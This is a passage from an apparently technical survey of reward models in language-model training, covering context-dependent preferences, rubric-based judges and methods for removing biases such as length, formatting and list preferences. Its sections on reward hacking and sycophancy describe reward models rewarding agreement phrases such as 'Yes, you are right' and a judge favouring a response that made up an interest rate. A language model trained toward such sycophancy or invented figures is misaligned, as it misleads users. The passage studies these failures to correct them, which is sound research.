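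A sensible test would use 200 pairs of responses, each under both prompts, with one human judgment per pair and prompt. That gives 800 reward model scores and 400 human judgments, and estimates the interaction in people's judgments with a standard error of 0.27. Different people should judge the two prompts, since anyone who sees the same texts twice is likely to guess the purpose of the test. The pairs should also cover at least about twenty situations, because 200 pairs about memorial services would provide little evidence about other situations.

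Pooling single judgments from many pairs makes the interaction look smaller, because log-odds computed from an averaged choice rate lie closer to zero than the average margin does. If people's margins vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, a true average interaction of 3 will look like about 2.5. To correct for this, the reward model's interaction should be computed the same way, by converting each margin to a predicted choice rate, averaging the rates within each context, and then converting the averages back to log-odds.

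### How close published tests come

Few tests of this kind seem to have appeared by late 2026, and the nearest ones do not test whether a reward model's preference for a single attribute changes with the prompt as people's does. The closest is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), in which language models wrote four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, and then four prompts, each suited to one of the responses. In a task about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Reward models score all four responses under every prompt.

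Each response is right under its own prompt and wrong under the other three. A score that ignored the prompt would therefore get 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time. Of the 24 reward models and judges tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on the pairwise comparisons, getting 70.0% right, and it picked the best of four 49.2% of the time. A much larger general-purpose model used as a judge did about equally well.

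Any two responses in a task produce two comparisons, one under each response's prompt. An accuracy of 70% means the Skywork model got both comparisons right for at least 40% of these pairs, which requires reversing its preference when the prompt changes. So the model has learned some conditional preferences, though it misses many. It performed much better in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, where it scored a response highest under the response's own prompt 99% of the time. It seems to detect a response on the wrong topic far more reliably than one in the wrong style.

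The 30% of comparisons that it got wrong are harder to interpret. Language models wrote and screened the material, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, so readers might dispute some of the labels. The styles also differ in several ways at once, including formality, conciseness and structure, so the results don't show how the prompt interacts with any one of them. And the prompts make the desired style fairly clear, so a reward model that can follow such requests may still miss that a bereaved mother would not want bullet points.

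Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four responses stayed the same. The Skywork model's ranking stayed the same in 58% of cases. A model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would reach 100%, so consistency is worth reporting only alongside accuracy.

A prompt can also affect a reward model's scores when it shouldn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested the same Skywork model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored each response under both versions. The researchers kept only responses whose wording would be the same for either version. On average, a response scored higher under the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points when the detail was race and 0.15 when it was gender. In the formula above,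 these are interactions of 0.18 and 0.30.

Those effects are small, but reinforcement learning would reward a chatbot for tailoring its answers to the user's race or gender. For most such prompts, people would presumably want an interaction of zero. A large interaction is therefore not inherently better than a small one, and the crossed test is informative only when the reward model's interaction is compared with people's.

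### Recovering the prompt from the response

If a prompt can be predicted from its responses, a developer can use this to make a reward model score responses on what the user asked for. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to predict a prompt's embedding from a response. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. The four responses share the prompt's intent but differ in style, so a decoder trained to predict the same prompt from all four should learn to ignore style.

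The decoder's squared error, $s$, measures how poorly a response reflects its prompt. Lu and colleagues tested it on 300 responses that people had preferred, each paired with a rewrite that was either longer or more flattering. The original had the lower error in 87.7% of pairs. This fell to 79.3% when training used only one response per prompt, and to 83.3% when it used four times as many prompts, still with one response each. Adding different responses to the same prompts helped more than adding the same number of responses to new prompts.

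However, the decoder did no better than chance, at 48.7%, in telling the response people had chosen from the one they had rejected. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it makes the error a separate signal that doesn't copy the annotators' biases. It also means the error could not replace human choices.

They add the error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r_c-r_r+k\,(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

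Here $c$ marks the chosen response, the subscript $r$ marks the rejected one, and $k$ sets the strength of the signal. The best-fitting score is lower than in ordinary training by $k$ times the response's error, so responses that stray from the prompt receive less reward.

With a nine-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, while RRM reached 85.9%. With a two-billion-parameter model, it rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by its results on RewardBench, so these figures probably overstate the gains slightly. The starting model matters at least as much as the method. Lu and colleagues' ordinary nine-billion-parameter model averaged 83.1% across RewardBench's four categories after training on 70,000 pairs, while Mao and colleagues' improved Llama model averaged 82% after training on 300,000 pairs from the same collection.

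Two tests with rewritten responses address the question of context more directly. In the first, the ordinary nine-billion-parameter model split its choices about 75 to 25 between a long and a short version of the same response, while the new model split them almost evenly. In the second, both versions were long but only one stayed on topic. The ordinary model chose the on-topic version 50% of the time, and the new model chose it 64% of the time.

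Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in the smaller one. A refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request, but it poorly reflects what the request was. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off for pairs where the chosen response has a much larger error than the rejected one, which reduces the loss in accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

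The method is a sensible remedy for padded or off-topic responses, but it is unlikely to teach a reward model when a list is appropriate. The two write-ups of the memorial service have the same content, so a decoder that ignores style will recover the same prompt from both. The two errors are then equal, whether the write-up is for the volunteers or for the mother, and the added term does not change the margin. A decoder that filters out style more thoroughly is therefore less able to help a reward model learn which style suits which reader.

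## Telling the reward model which criteria apply

A reward model cannot infer from "Write up these notes for Sam" alone whether Sam needs instructions or condolences. Someone who knows the purpose can supply this hidden context by adding a description of the situation or a list of criteria to the input. This helps only if the reward model uses the added text. In 2024, Pitis and colleagues set out to test whether reward models do, but they found no public dataset in which the stated context strongly determined the preferred response, so they built one.

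### Guessing the context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues start by splitting a reward model's error into two parts. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true margin between two responses in context $z$, and $p(z \mid x)$ the probability of that context given the prompt. Hats mark the reward model's estimates. Then

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big| \;\le\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big| \;+\; \sum_z \big|\hat\Delta_z\big|\,\big|p(z \mid x)-\hat p(z \mid x)\big|$$

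The left-hand sum is the error in judging the responses within each context, and the right-hand sum is the error in inferring which context applies.

Suppose Sam's mother has died, so the true margin for a list is −1. A reward model given this fact would predict −0.5. Without it, the model scores the list as if Sam wants instructions and predicts +1.5. The total error is 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from judging and 2 from the wrong assumption, so it equals the bound. When the two errors have opposite signs, they partly cancel and the total is smaller.

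The bound follows from the triangle inequality and holds for any set of contexts, so it is not evidence that adding context helps. It is useful for deciding what to measure. If a developer states the right context, the inference error disappears and only the judging error remains. But a very detailed context can be as hard to infer as the preference itself. Given the context "the preferred response is the prose one", judging is trivial, but working out that context is as hard as answering the original question. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that error shifts smoothly from judging to inference as contexts become more detailed.

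### Pairs in which the context decides

Their "reasonable preference reversal" dataset has two responses to each prompt and two contexts, one favouring each response. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The contexts come in two forms:

- A criterion names what matters. One criterion for the pizza essay is the use of verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other is attention to the economic impact on the food industry.
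- A scenario describes the user's situation and leaves the criterion to be inferred. In one, a student is writing the essay for a nutrition class, and in the other, for a business studies competition.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, responses and scenarios, starting from about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. It then checked its own proposals, and had been told to expect most to fail. This left 10,167 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

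| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People, 100 pairs of each | – | 97% | 95% |

Without the context, the models can do no better than chance. UltraRM, an ordinary scalar reward model, is 87.6% accurate when given a criterion, which implies that it reverses its preference on at least about three quarters of the pairs. With scenarios, the same calculation gives a minimum of only a little over half. Existing reward models therefore do respond to stated context, and they respond better when it names the criterion directly.

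The fine-tuned model learned from about 34,000 comparisons. Some 20,000 came from the new dataset, and the rest came from UltraFeedback with a vague context such as "Overall quality" attached. The model's nearly perfect scores are on test pairs produced by the same process as the training pairs, so Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test. Its contexts are system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot) written by other researchers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on this benchmark from 67.9% to 78.7%.

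To avoid pairs whose right answer was debatable, Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the data easy. In the pizza example, each response nearly repeats the wording of its criterion, so a model could do well by matching words. The people in the last row were the researchers themselves, who judged without seeing the labels.

The data also don't test whether a reward model can reverse its preference for a single attribute, because GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to choose unrelated criteria and avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. A high score shows that a reward model can change which attribute counts most, but not that it would start penalizing lists when told that the reader is grieving.

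### Criteria that contradict ordinary preferences

A harder test uses a criterion that conflicts with general quality. Pitis and colleagues took pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and told the reward model that they were looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that fully followed this instruction would reverse its usual rankings. UltraRM's rankings match users' choices 77.1% of the time without any instruction, so reversing them would lower the match to about 23%. With the instruction, they still matched 71.9% of the time.

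Larger general-purpose models followed the instruction more often. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement, for example, fell from 72.0% to 39.3%. The fine-tuned model's agreement fell from 77.2% to 51.8%, so it also followed the instruction only partly. UltraRM did better on Preference Bench, a set of pairs written by GPT-4, where its agreement fell from 88.8% to 46.7%.

Nobody trains a reward model to look for bad answers, so some failure is unsurprising. But the result changes how to interpret UltraRM's 87.6%. The model uses the context to break a tie between two good responses, but makes little use of it when it has to overcome a strong general preference. A reward model that strongly favours lists might therefore pass the pizza test and still choose the bulleted condolence letter.

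### How much a guessed context helps

Real prompts seldom state which criterion applies. For each of 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 infer a likely criterion from the prompt and both responses. In a second version, GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen.

| Model | No context | Guessed criterion | Criterion written knowing the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
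| UltraRM | 77.1% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |

The last column isn't a fair measure of accuracy, because the criterion can give away the answer. It does show that the fine-tuned model could account for most choices if given the right criterion. A criterion guessed by GPT-4 adds only about a point, which suggests that on ordinary data the main difficulty is inferring the context. The gain may also be small because GPT-4's guesses mostly repeat criteria that a reward model already applies.

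One way round the problem is to learn a context once and reuse it. GPT-4 Turbo played five invented users, each with a paragraph-long profile, and labelled the pizza-style test pairs as each user would. The fine-tuned model matched 52.8% of these labels without the user's profile and 80.3% with it. When GPT-4 inferred the profile from the user's earlier choices, the model matched 63.7% of the labels with two choices and 76.2% with 32. Real people may be harder to summarise than users played by GPT-4.

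*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that even the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scores below 76% in every domain. Larger size helps little. InternLM2's reward model with seven billion parameters beats the one with 20 billion in all three domains.

A developer can also give the reward model examples of past choices instead of a description. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes up to 64 examples along with the pair to be judged. When the examples reverse the usual preference for safe or helpful responses, the more examples the model gets, the more it follows the reversed preference. Ordinary reward models do not improve when given the same examples.

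*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check on whether such a model uses the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in its examples or only the texts. The check swaps the labels in some of the examples and leaves every text unchanged. It keeps only cases where the swap reverses the correct answer under the dataset's own rules, so a model that has understood the examples should change its prediction.

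### Reward models that follow written principles

Pitis and colleagues mostly added text to the prompts of existing reward models. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to apply a stated principle. The eight-billion-parameter generative model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses.

The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favouring clear language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for RABench, their test. Four large language models ranked the responses under each principle, and an algorithm kept the longest ranking in which enough judges, for instance three of the four, supported each pairwise preference. The researchers then trained the reward model with reinforcement learning, penalising it more for confusing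 a very good response with a poor one than for swapping two of similar quality.

On RABench, RewardAnything ranked 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from. Three scalar reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, RewardAnything's accuracy fell to 67.4%, so including the principles raised it by about 14 points.

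These figures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that supplied the correct answers, which presumably raises its score. The test also doesn't present the same responses under opposing principles. Ten language models wrote responses intended to follow the principle, and the more capable models presumably both followed it better and wrote better in general. A reward model can therefore score above 50% by recognising good writing, which isn't possible with the pizza data.

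Yu and colleagues also report that RewardAnything scores 86.4% on RM-Bench with a principle that puts accuracy above style and length. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, object to how this score was averaged. Weighting the four subject areas equally gives 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of RM-R1, a reward model that writes its own criteria. The principle seems to reduce bias toward elaborate style, since RewardAnything scores 84.4% on the hard pairs, ten points above Qwen3-8B with the same principle. But the newer Skywork models mentioned earlier do even better on those pairs without a principle, so stating a criterion is only one way to correct a general bias.

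*RLBFF*, from NVIDIA, takes its principles from comments that more than 7,000 human annotators had written on pairs of responses. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no judgments, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The researchers then kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same response had mentioned something similar. This reduced about 1.2 million judgments to 100,000, covering 1,414 distinct principles. Three volunteers checked a sample of the judgments, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

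The trained model receives a prompt, a response and one principle chosen by the user, and predicts whether the response satisfies that principle. An ordinary reward model's score reflects both whether a response is concise, for example, and whether concision matters for that prompt. This model predicts only whether the response is concise, so someone must still decide whether concision matters. The filter also has a drawback, since it discards anything that only one annotator cared about, and with it much of the evidence that people judge by different criteria.

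### A separate rubric for each prompt

A fixed list of principles can't anticipate that a condolence letter should mention the dead woman by name. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have GPT-5 write a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before any responses exist. A smaller model writes short programs for requirements that code can check, such as a word limit. During training, another model marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met (1, ½ or 0) and separately gives the whole response a mark out of ten. The reward is

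$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha\, s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

where $s_r$ is the weighted average over the criteria, $s_c$ the share of programs that the response passes, $s_g$ the overall mark divided by ten, and $\alpha$ the weight on that mark. If the prompt has nothing that code can check, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$.

Suppose the rubric for a condolence letter has three criteria: it reads like a personal letter (weight 3), it acknowledges the death (weight 2) and it offers help (weight 1). A prose letter that meets all three gets $s_r = 1$. The bulleted version fails the first and gets $(0+2+1)/6 = 0.5$. If GPT-5 had left out the first criterion, both versions would get 1, and only the overall mark could distinguish them.

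The results are consistent with this. On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone scored 77.0% and the overall mark alone scored 80.0%. Together they scored 84.7%, and adding the programs raised the score to 85.1%. A Skywork scalar reward model with eight billion parameters scored 84.1%.

Weng and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with each reward. Its average score on two instruction-following tests and one writing test rose from 40.3 to 49.9 with the full reward, and to 44.2 with the Skywork model. On the writing test, the two rewards led to almost the same score, 59.3 and 58.7. Most of the full reward's advantage came from following explicit instructions, where the prompt already states the criteria. The evidence that generated rubrics capture unstated criteria is weaker.

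### Scoring attributes separately

Other reward models keep the criteria fixed and let the prompt decide how much each one counts. ArmoRM is the best-known example. It has 19 outputs, or heads, each with a label such as helpfulness, honesty or verbosity. A small gating network reads the prompt and sets a weight for each head, and the final score is the weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,h_k(x,y)$$

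*ENCORE* (2025) describes this design along with a relative in which a second network selects the safety rules relevant to each input.

The weights allow conditional preferences even if no head depends on the prompt. Suppose a list scores 3 points more than prose on a structure head and 3 points less on a warmth head. If the prompt asks for instructions, and the weights are 0.8 for structure and 0.2 for warmth, the list's margin over prose is $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = +1.8$. If the prompt asks for a letter and the weights are swapped, the margin is −1.8.

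If the weights can't be negative and the heads ignore the prompt, the gating network can reduce an attribute's weight to zero but can't make the attribute count against a response. The reversal in the example depends on the list also losing points for warmth. If bullets affected only the structure head, the margin for lists would shrink in letters but never fall below zero.

A tester can see which head raised a score, but the head may not measure the quality in its label. The label comes from the ratings the head learned to predict, and ratings for different qualities tend to rise and fall together, as those for truthfulness and instruction-following do in UltraFeedback. A head trained on ratings for one quality can predict most of them correctly by tracking the other.

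All the heads also use the same internal representation of the text, which may not separate the two qualities. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) builds on this overlap by assuming that the combined attribute scores rise with overall preference. The overlap helps accuracy, but it makes it harder to raise the weight on honesty without also raising the weight on whatever is correlated with it.

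Testing a head requires pairs of responses that differ only in its attribute. On ordinary preference data, even a good head can score no better than chance, because annotators were choosing for other reasons. The gating weights need a separate test that changes the prompt and keeps the responses fixed.

### Who writes the criteria

All of these methods depend on someone knowing the right criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it matters who writes them. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses that are hard to judge, many because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. Language models then judged the pairs with no criteria, with their own criteria, and with the annotators' criteria.

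| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | People's criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with people's criteria than with their own. The gap was about as wide for GPT-5.1 as for the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so scale alone is unlikely to close it. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o mini, which scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. ArmoRM, which uses fixed criteria, scored 50.3%.

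Depending on the method, the generated criteria covered 26% to 54% of what the annotators had asked for, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the annotators' lists. They tended to miss implicit requirements, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people, which the prompt doesn't mention. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds a similar gap in medicine, where generated rubrics lack the detailed clinical criteria that people include.

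The wrong criteria can reverse a judge's preference. In one prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. Under the annotators' criteria, a good response asks for the rate. The generated criteria were about correct arithmetic instead, so the judge using them preferred a response that made up a rate of 3%.

Results on the hard pairs exaggerate how much criteria matter, because Zhang and colleagues chose many of those pairs to mislead a judge that relies on its overall impression. On ordinary pairs, a judge does well with its overall impression, and a poor rubric makes it less accurate. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge averaged 87.0% on three general benchmarks with no rubric, 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, 68.1% with rubrics from another automatic method, and 87.2% with the paper's own learned rubrics. A developer who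 can't get good criteria is probably better off using none, or combining the criteria with an overall score, as Weng and colleagues do.

A judge given good criteria can still choose the wrong response. With the annotators' lists of criteria, the best judge in *RubricBench* got 15% of pairs wrong. In one case, the judge marked a response as failing a requirement for complete, reusable code, then chose it anyway for its better explanation.

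Some developers derive the criteria from recorded choices. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates rubrics by contrasting the chosen response with the rejected one, then discards any rubric that doesn't reproduce the choice. The remaining rubrics fit the data, but they may not reflect the annotator's reasons. If an annotator picked the longer response out of habit, a rubric based on thoroughness will pass the filter.

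Asking people for their reasons is safer. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI agents that send messages on a user's behalf and may reveal too much. It collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, each with a written explanation. The judge scores each new response using what people said about two earlier responses to the same prompt. *PrivacyAlign* found that this makes judges more reliable and can train better agents than a reward model trained on the same annotations. However, the method requires at least two annotators for every training prompt, and annotators agreed on only 78.1% of preferences, so the judge sometimes receives conflicting reasons.

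### Testing whether the criteria are used well

A criterion that is correct in general can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose a user whose profile says they like lists asks for a letter to a bereaved friend. A reward model that always applies the profile will choose a reply with bullet points. *PairPref* (2026) tests assistants on this problem. It keeps the stored preference, the request and four candidate replies the same, and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version but not in the other. The design would work equally well for reward models.

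For the two write-ups of the memorial service, a tester could start with a prompt that doesn't mention the reader and score both responses under five additions:

- **Nothing.** This gives the margin that the reward model assumes by default.
- **The reader, as a scenario.** The margin should favour the list for the volunteers and the prose for the mother, by about as much as people's does.
- **The criterion itself.** If the model succeeds here and fails with the scenario, it can follow criteria but not infer them.
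- **An irrelevant fact**, such as the colour of the hall. The margin should stay at its default.
- **A profile saying that the user likes lists.** This should matter for the volunteers and hardly at all for the mother.

Each addition to the prompt needs to be tested in several wordings, because rewording can change the ranking. In Zhou and Li's test, the large general-purpose judge matched the Skywork model's accuracy, but its ranking stayed the same across two rewordings of the prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model.

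## Training away unwanted attribute effects

Stating the right criterion often fails to overcome a reward model's general biases, such as one toward lists. Developers can instead try to remove the bias by changing the training pairs, the weight of each pair, the loss or the finished model. Most published fixes are designed to reduce the attribute's effect to zero, so that adding it leaves the score unchanged. That makes sense for an attribute nobody cares about, such as whether a response starts with a vowel, but not for lists, which people like in instructions and dislike in letters of condolence.

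### Adding pairs that show what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add two kinds of artificial pair to ordinary preference data. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. A language model reads a prompt with its two responses and lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of those attributes, changing as little else as possible. The better version of the two gets the label "chosen".
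3. The researchers take pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, and attach them to an unrelated prompt. Neither response answers it, so they label the pair a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs, and the researchers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train the final reward model on everything together.

For a tie with margin $m$, the loss is $-\tfrac12[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)]$, which is lowest when $m=0$. Crome never edits unwanted attributes directly, so nobody has to list them. If a clearer rewrite is also longer, a tie between the two versions under an unrelated prompt is evidence that length alone should not raise the reward.

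The ties also penalize a reward model for ignoring the prompt. Suppose a pair appears once with its own prompt, where the first response is better, and once with an unrelated prompt, as a tie. A score that ignores the prompt has the same margin in both cases. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.56, at a margin of 1.10, while a score that uses the prompt can get close to 0.35. Ordinary preference data rarely provide this training signal because they rarely contain the same two responses under two prompts. But the ties only teach the reward model to switch a preference off, while a preference for lists has to reverse depending on the prompt.

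The researchers trained on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. RRM, the method that adds mismatched prompts and responses, is the main comparison. For Bradley-Terry reward models, accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

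Much of the gain came from safety questions, where the largest model scored 84.1% with Crome and 73.1% with RRM. Crome did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions, scoring 65.8% against 69.2%. A pairwise version of the same model gained up to 9.1 points on reWordBench, which rewrites test items without changing their meaning, and did better on 21 of 23 kinds of rewrite. Every version of Crome with some form of tie beat the version without ties.

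Crome assumes that only the attributes on the language model's list matter. If the list for a condolence letter includes "reads like a personal letter", a degraded version might well have bullet points, and the reward model would learn that bullet points make such a letter worse. If the list omits that attribute, Crome treats formatting as irrelevant. The *RubricBench* comparison with human criteria showed that language models often miss such implicit requirements.

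### Giving less weight to pairs that turn on surface form

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, keep the original pairs and labels, as Mao and colleagues' method of ordering pairs does, but change how much each pair counts. Fixed rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases. In maths and code, a rewrite has to preserve key elements such as the numbers. During training, the current reward model scores the rewrites against the unchanged rejected response. If $m$ is the original margin and $m'_k$ the margin after rewrite $k$ of $K$, the pair's sensitivity $s$ and weight $w$ are

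$$s=\frac1K\sum_k |m-m'_k| \;+\; \mu\,\frac1K\sum_k \mathbb{1}[m'_k<0], \qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

The second term, with strength $\mu$, adds a penalty for rewrites that flip the preference. If a pair's only rewrite lowers its margin from 1.2 to 0.7, the pair keeps half its weight. If the rewrite lowers the margin to −0.3, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 2.6 and 0.1 points, respectively. The best newer Skywork models still score far higher on the hard pairs.

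The results depend on when the weights are computed. When they were computed once, before training, the smaller model scored 66.4% overall on RM-Bench, below the 69.0% it reached with ordinary training. Recomputing them throughout training raised the score to 73.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet developed the shortcuts that the weights are meant to detect.

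They acknowledge that the method probes only the chosen response, which makes its correction for formatting lopsided. A pair loses weight when the chosen response is a list, because stripping the formatting changes the margin, but it keeps its full weight when the chosen response is a plain paragraph, which has no formatting to strip. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ only in formatting, and people's margins for lists are the usual +2 in instructions and −1 in letters. With unlimited data and weights held constant within each training step, the reward model would settle at about +0.7 in instructions and −3.3 in letters. Both signs are right, but the average over the two contexts falls from people's +0.5 to −1.3. The distortion is probably smaller for real pairs, which differ in other ways too.

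### Making scores independent of a chosen attribute

A more direct approach is to name the unwanted attribute and penalise any relationship between it and the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort responses into bins by the attribute, for example by length, and add a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{MMD}(P_i,P_j)$$

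Here $P_i$ is the distribution of scores in bin $i$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. The result is called a causal reward model. The unconditional version compares bins using all their responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses with chosen ones and rejected with rejected. "Conditional" refers to this label, and neither version accounts for the prompt's purpose.

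Making scores independent of an attribute is different from giving the attribute no effect. In an earlier example, accuracy added 3 points and list format added none, but lists averaged 2.4 points and prose 1.5 because lists were accurate more often. The unconditional penalty pushes these averages together. The reward model can reduce the penalty by subtracting 0.9 points from lists, which creates a bias against them. Wang and colleagues recognise that independence is necessary but not sufficient for the invariance they want.

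Their test of sycophancy illustrates an advantage of the conditional penalty. The prompts contain a user's tentative but correct answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. If a reward model gives 1 to every chosen response and 0 to every rejected one, responses with the phrase average 0.8 and those without it average 0.2, so the unconditional penalty is positive even though the model scores every response correctly. Among chosen responses, both averages are 1, so the conditional penalty is zero.

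The researchers used each reward model to train a language model based on Llama 3 8B, and tested the language models:

| Result after reinforcement learning | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts where all 50 replies used the phrase | 92.7% | 62.6% | 19.8% |
| Accuracy on film reviews mentioning a misleading concept | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

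For the film reviews, the researchers skewed the training data so that positive reviews all involved one concept, such as comedy. The conditional version reduced the resulting bias most, but it left the language model much less accurate than ordinary training did. On restaurant reviews, though, the conditional version was the more accurate of the two in most cases. Neither version is clearly better, so a developer would have to try both.

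Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, warn that matching distributions can push together the scores of responses that differ in quality. They instead compare the two responses in each pair. A second network predicts from the reward model's internal representations how the two differ in the attribute, such as which is longer, and training penalises representations that make this prediction easy. Unlike a correlation, the penalty also covers nonlinear relationships. But it leaves less room for conditional preferences. In data that consist mostly of instructions, a representation of whether the formatting suits the prompt nearly always reveals whether the response is a list, so training penalises it too.

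### Splitting the representation in two

The factored reward model of Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, needs no named attribute. It splits the internal representation of a prompt and response into a "causal" part, which alone determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. Four pressures shape the split:

- The causal part has to predict people's choices.
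- A penalty limits how much information each part carries.
- The two parts together have to be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
- An extra network tries to predict the choices from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make it fail.

The researchers planted a cue in Anthropic's HH data by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. At test time they added it to 30% of each. Accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, for an ordinary reward model started from Qwen2.5-7B, and by 1.7 points, to 70.6%, for the factored model started from the same base. Without the planted phrase, the factored model's accuracy was 72.3% on this data and 62.3% on four other dialogue tests, compared with 70.6% and 59.7% for the ordinary model. On maths, where both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the factored model's accuracy was 70.1%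 on familiar problems and 85.6% on others, compared with 67.9% and 83.0% for the ordinary model.

It is not obvious why the method should reject the planted phrase. The phrase predicts choices in the training data, so the first pressure favours keeping it in the causal part and the last favours removing it from the other part. The limit on information probably explains much of the rejection, because an earlier method with such a limit but no split lost only 4.0 points.

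Yang and colleagues also report that the factored model's average score hardly varies with the length of a maths solution. That average covers different problems, so it includes the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. It does not show how the score changes when one solution becomes longer.

### Removing a direction from the activations

A developer who cannot retrain a reward model can edit its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *One Bias After Another* does this with one direction for each bias. For length, the researchers collected concise and long-winded correct answers to the same maths problems, averaging 171 and 477 words. They averaged the final-layer activations of each group, and the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives the direction $p$. For any new response with activation $h$, they then compute

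$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

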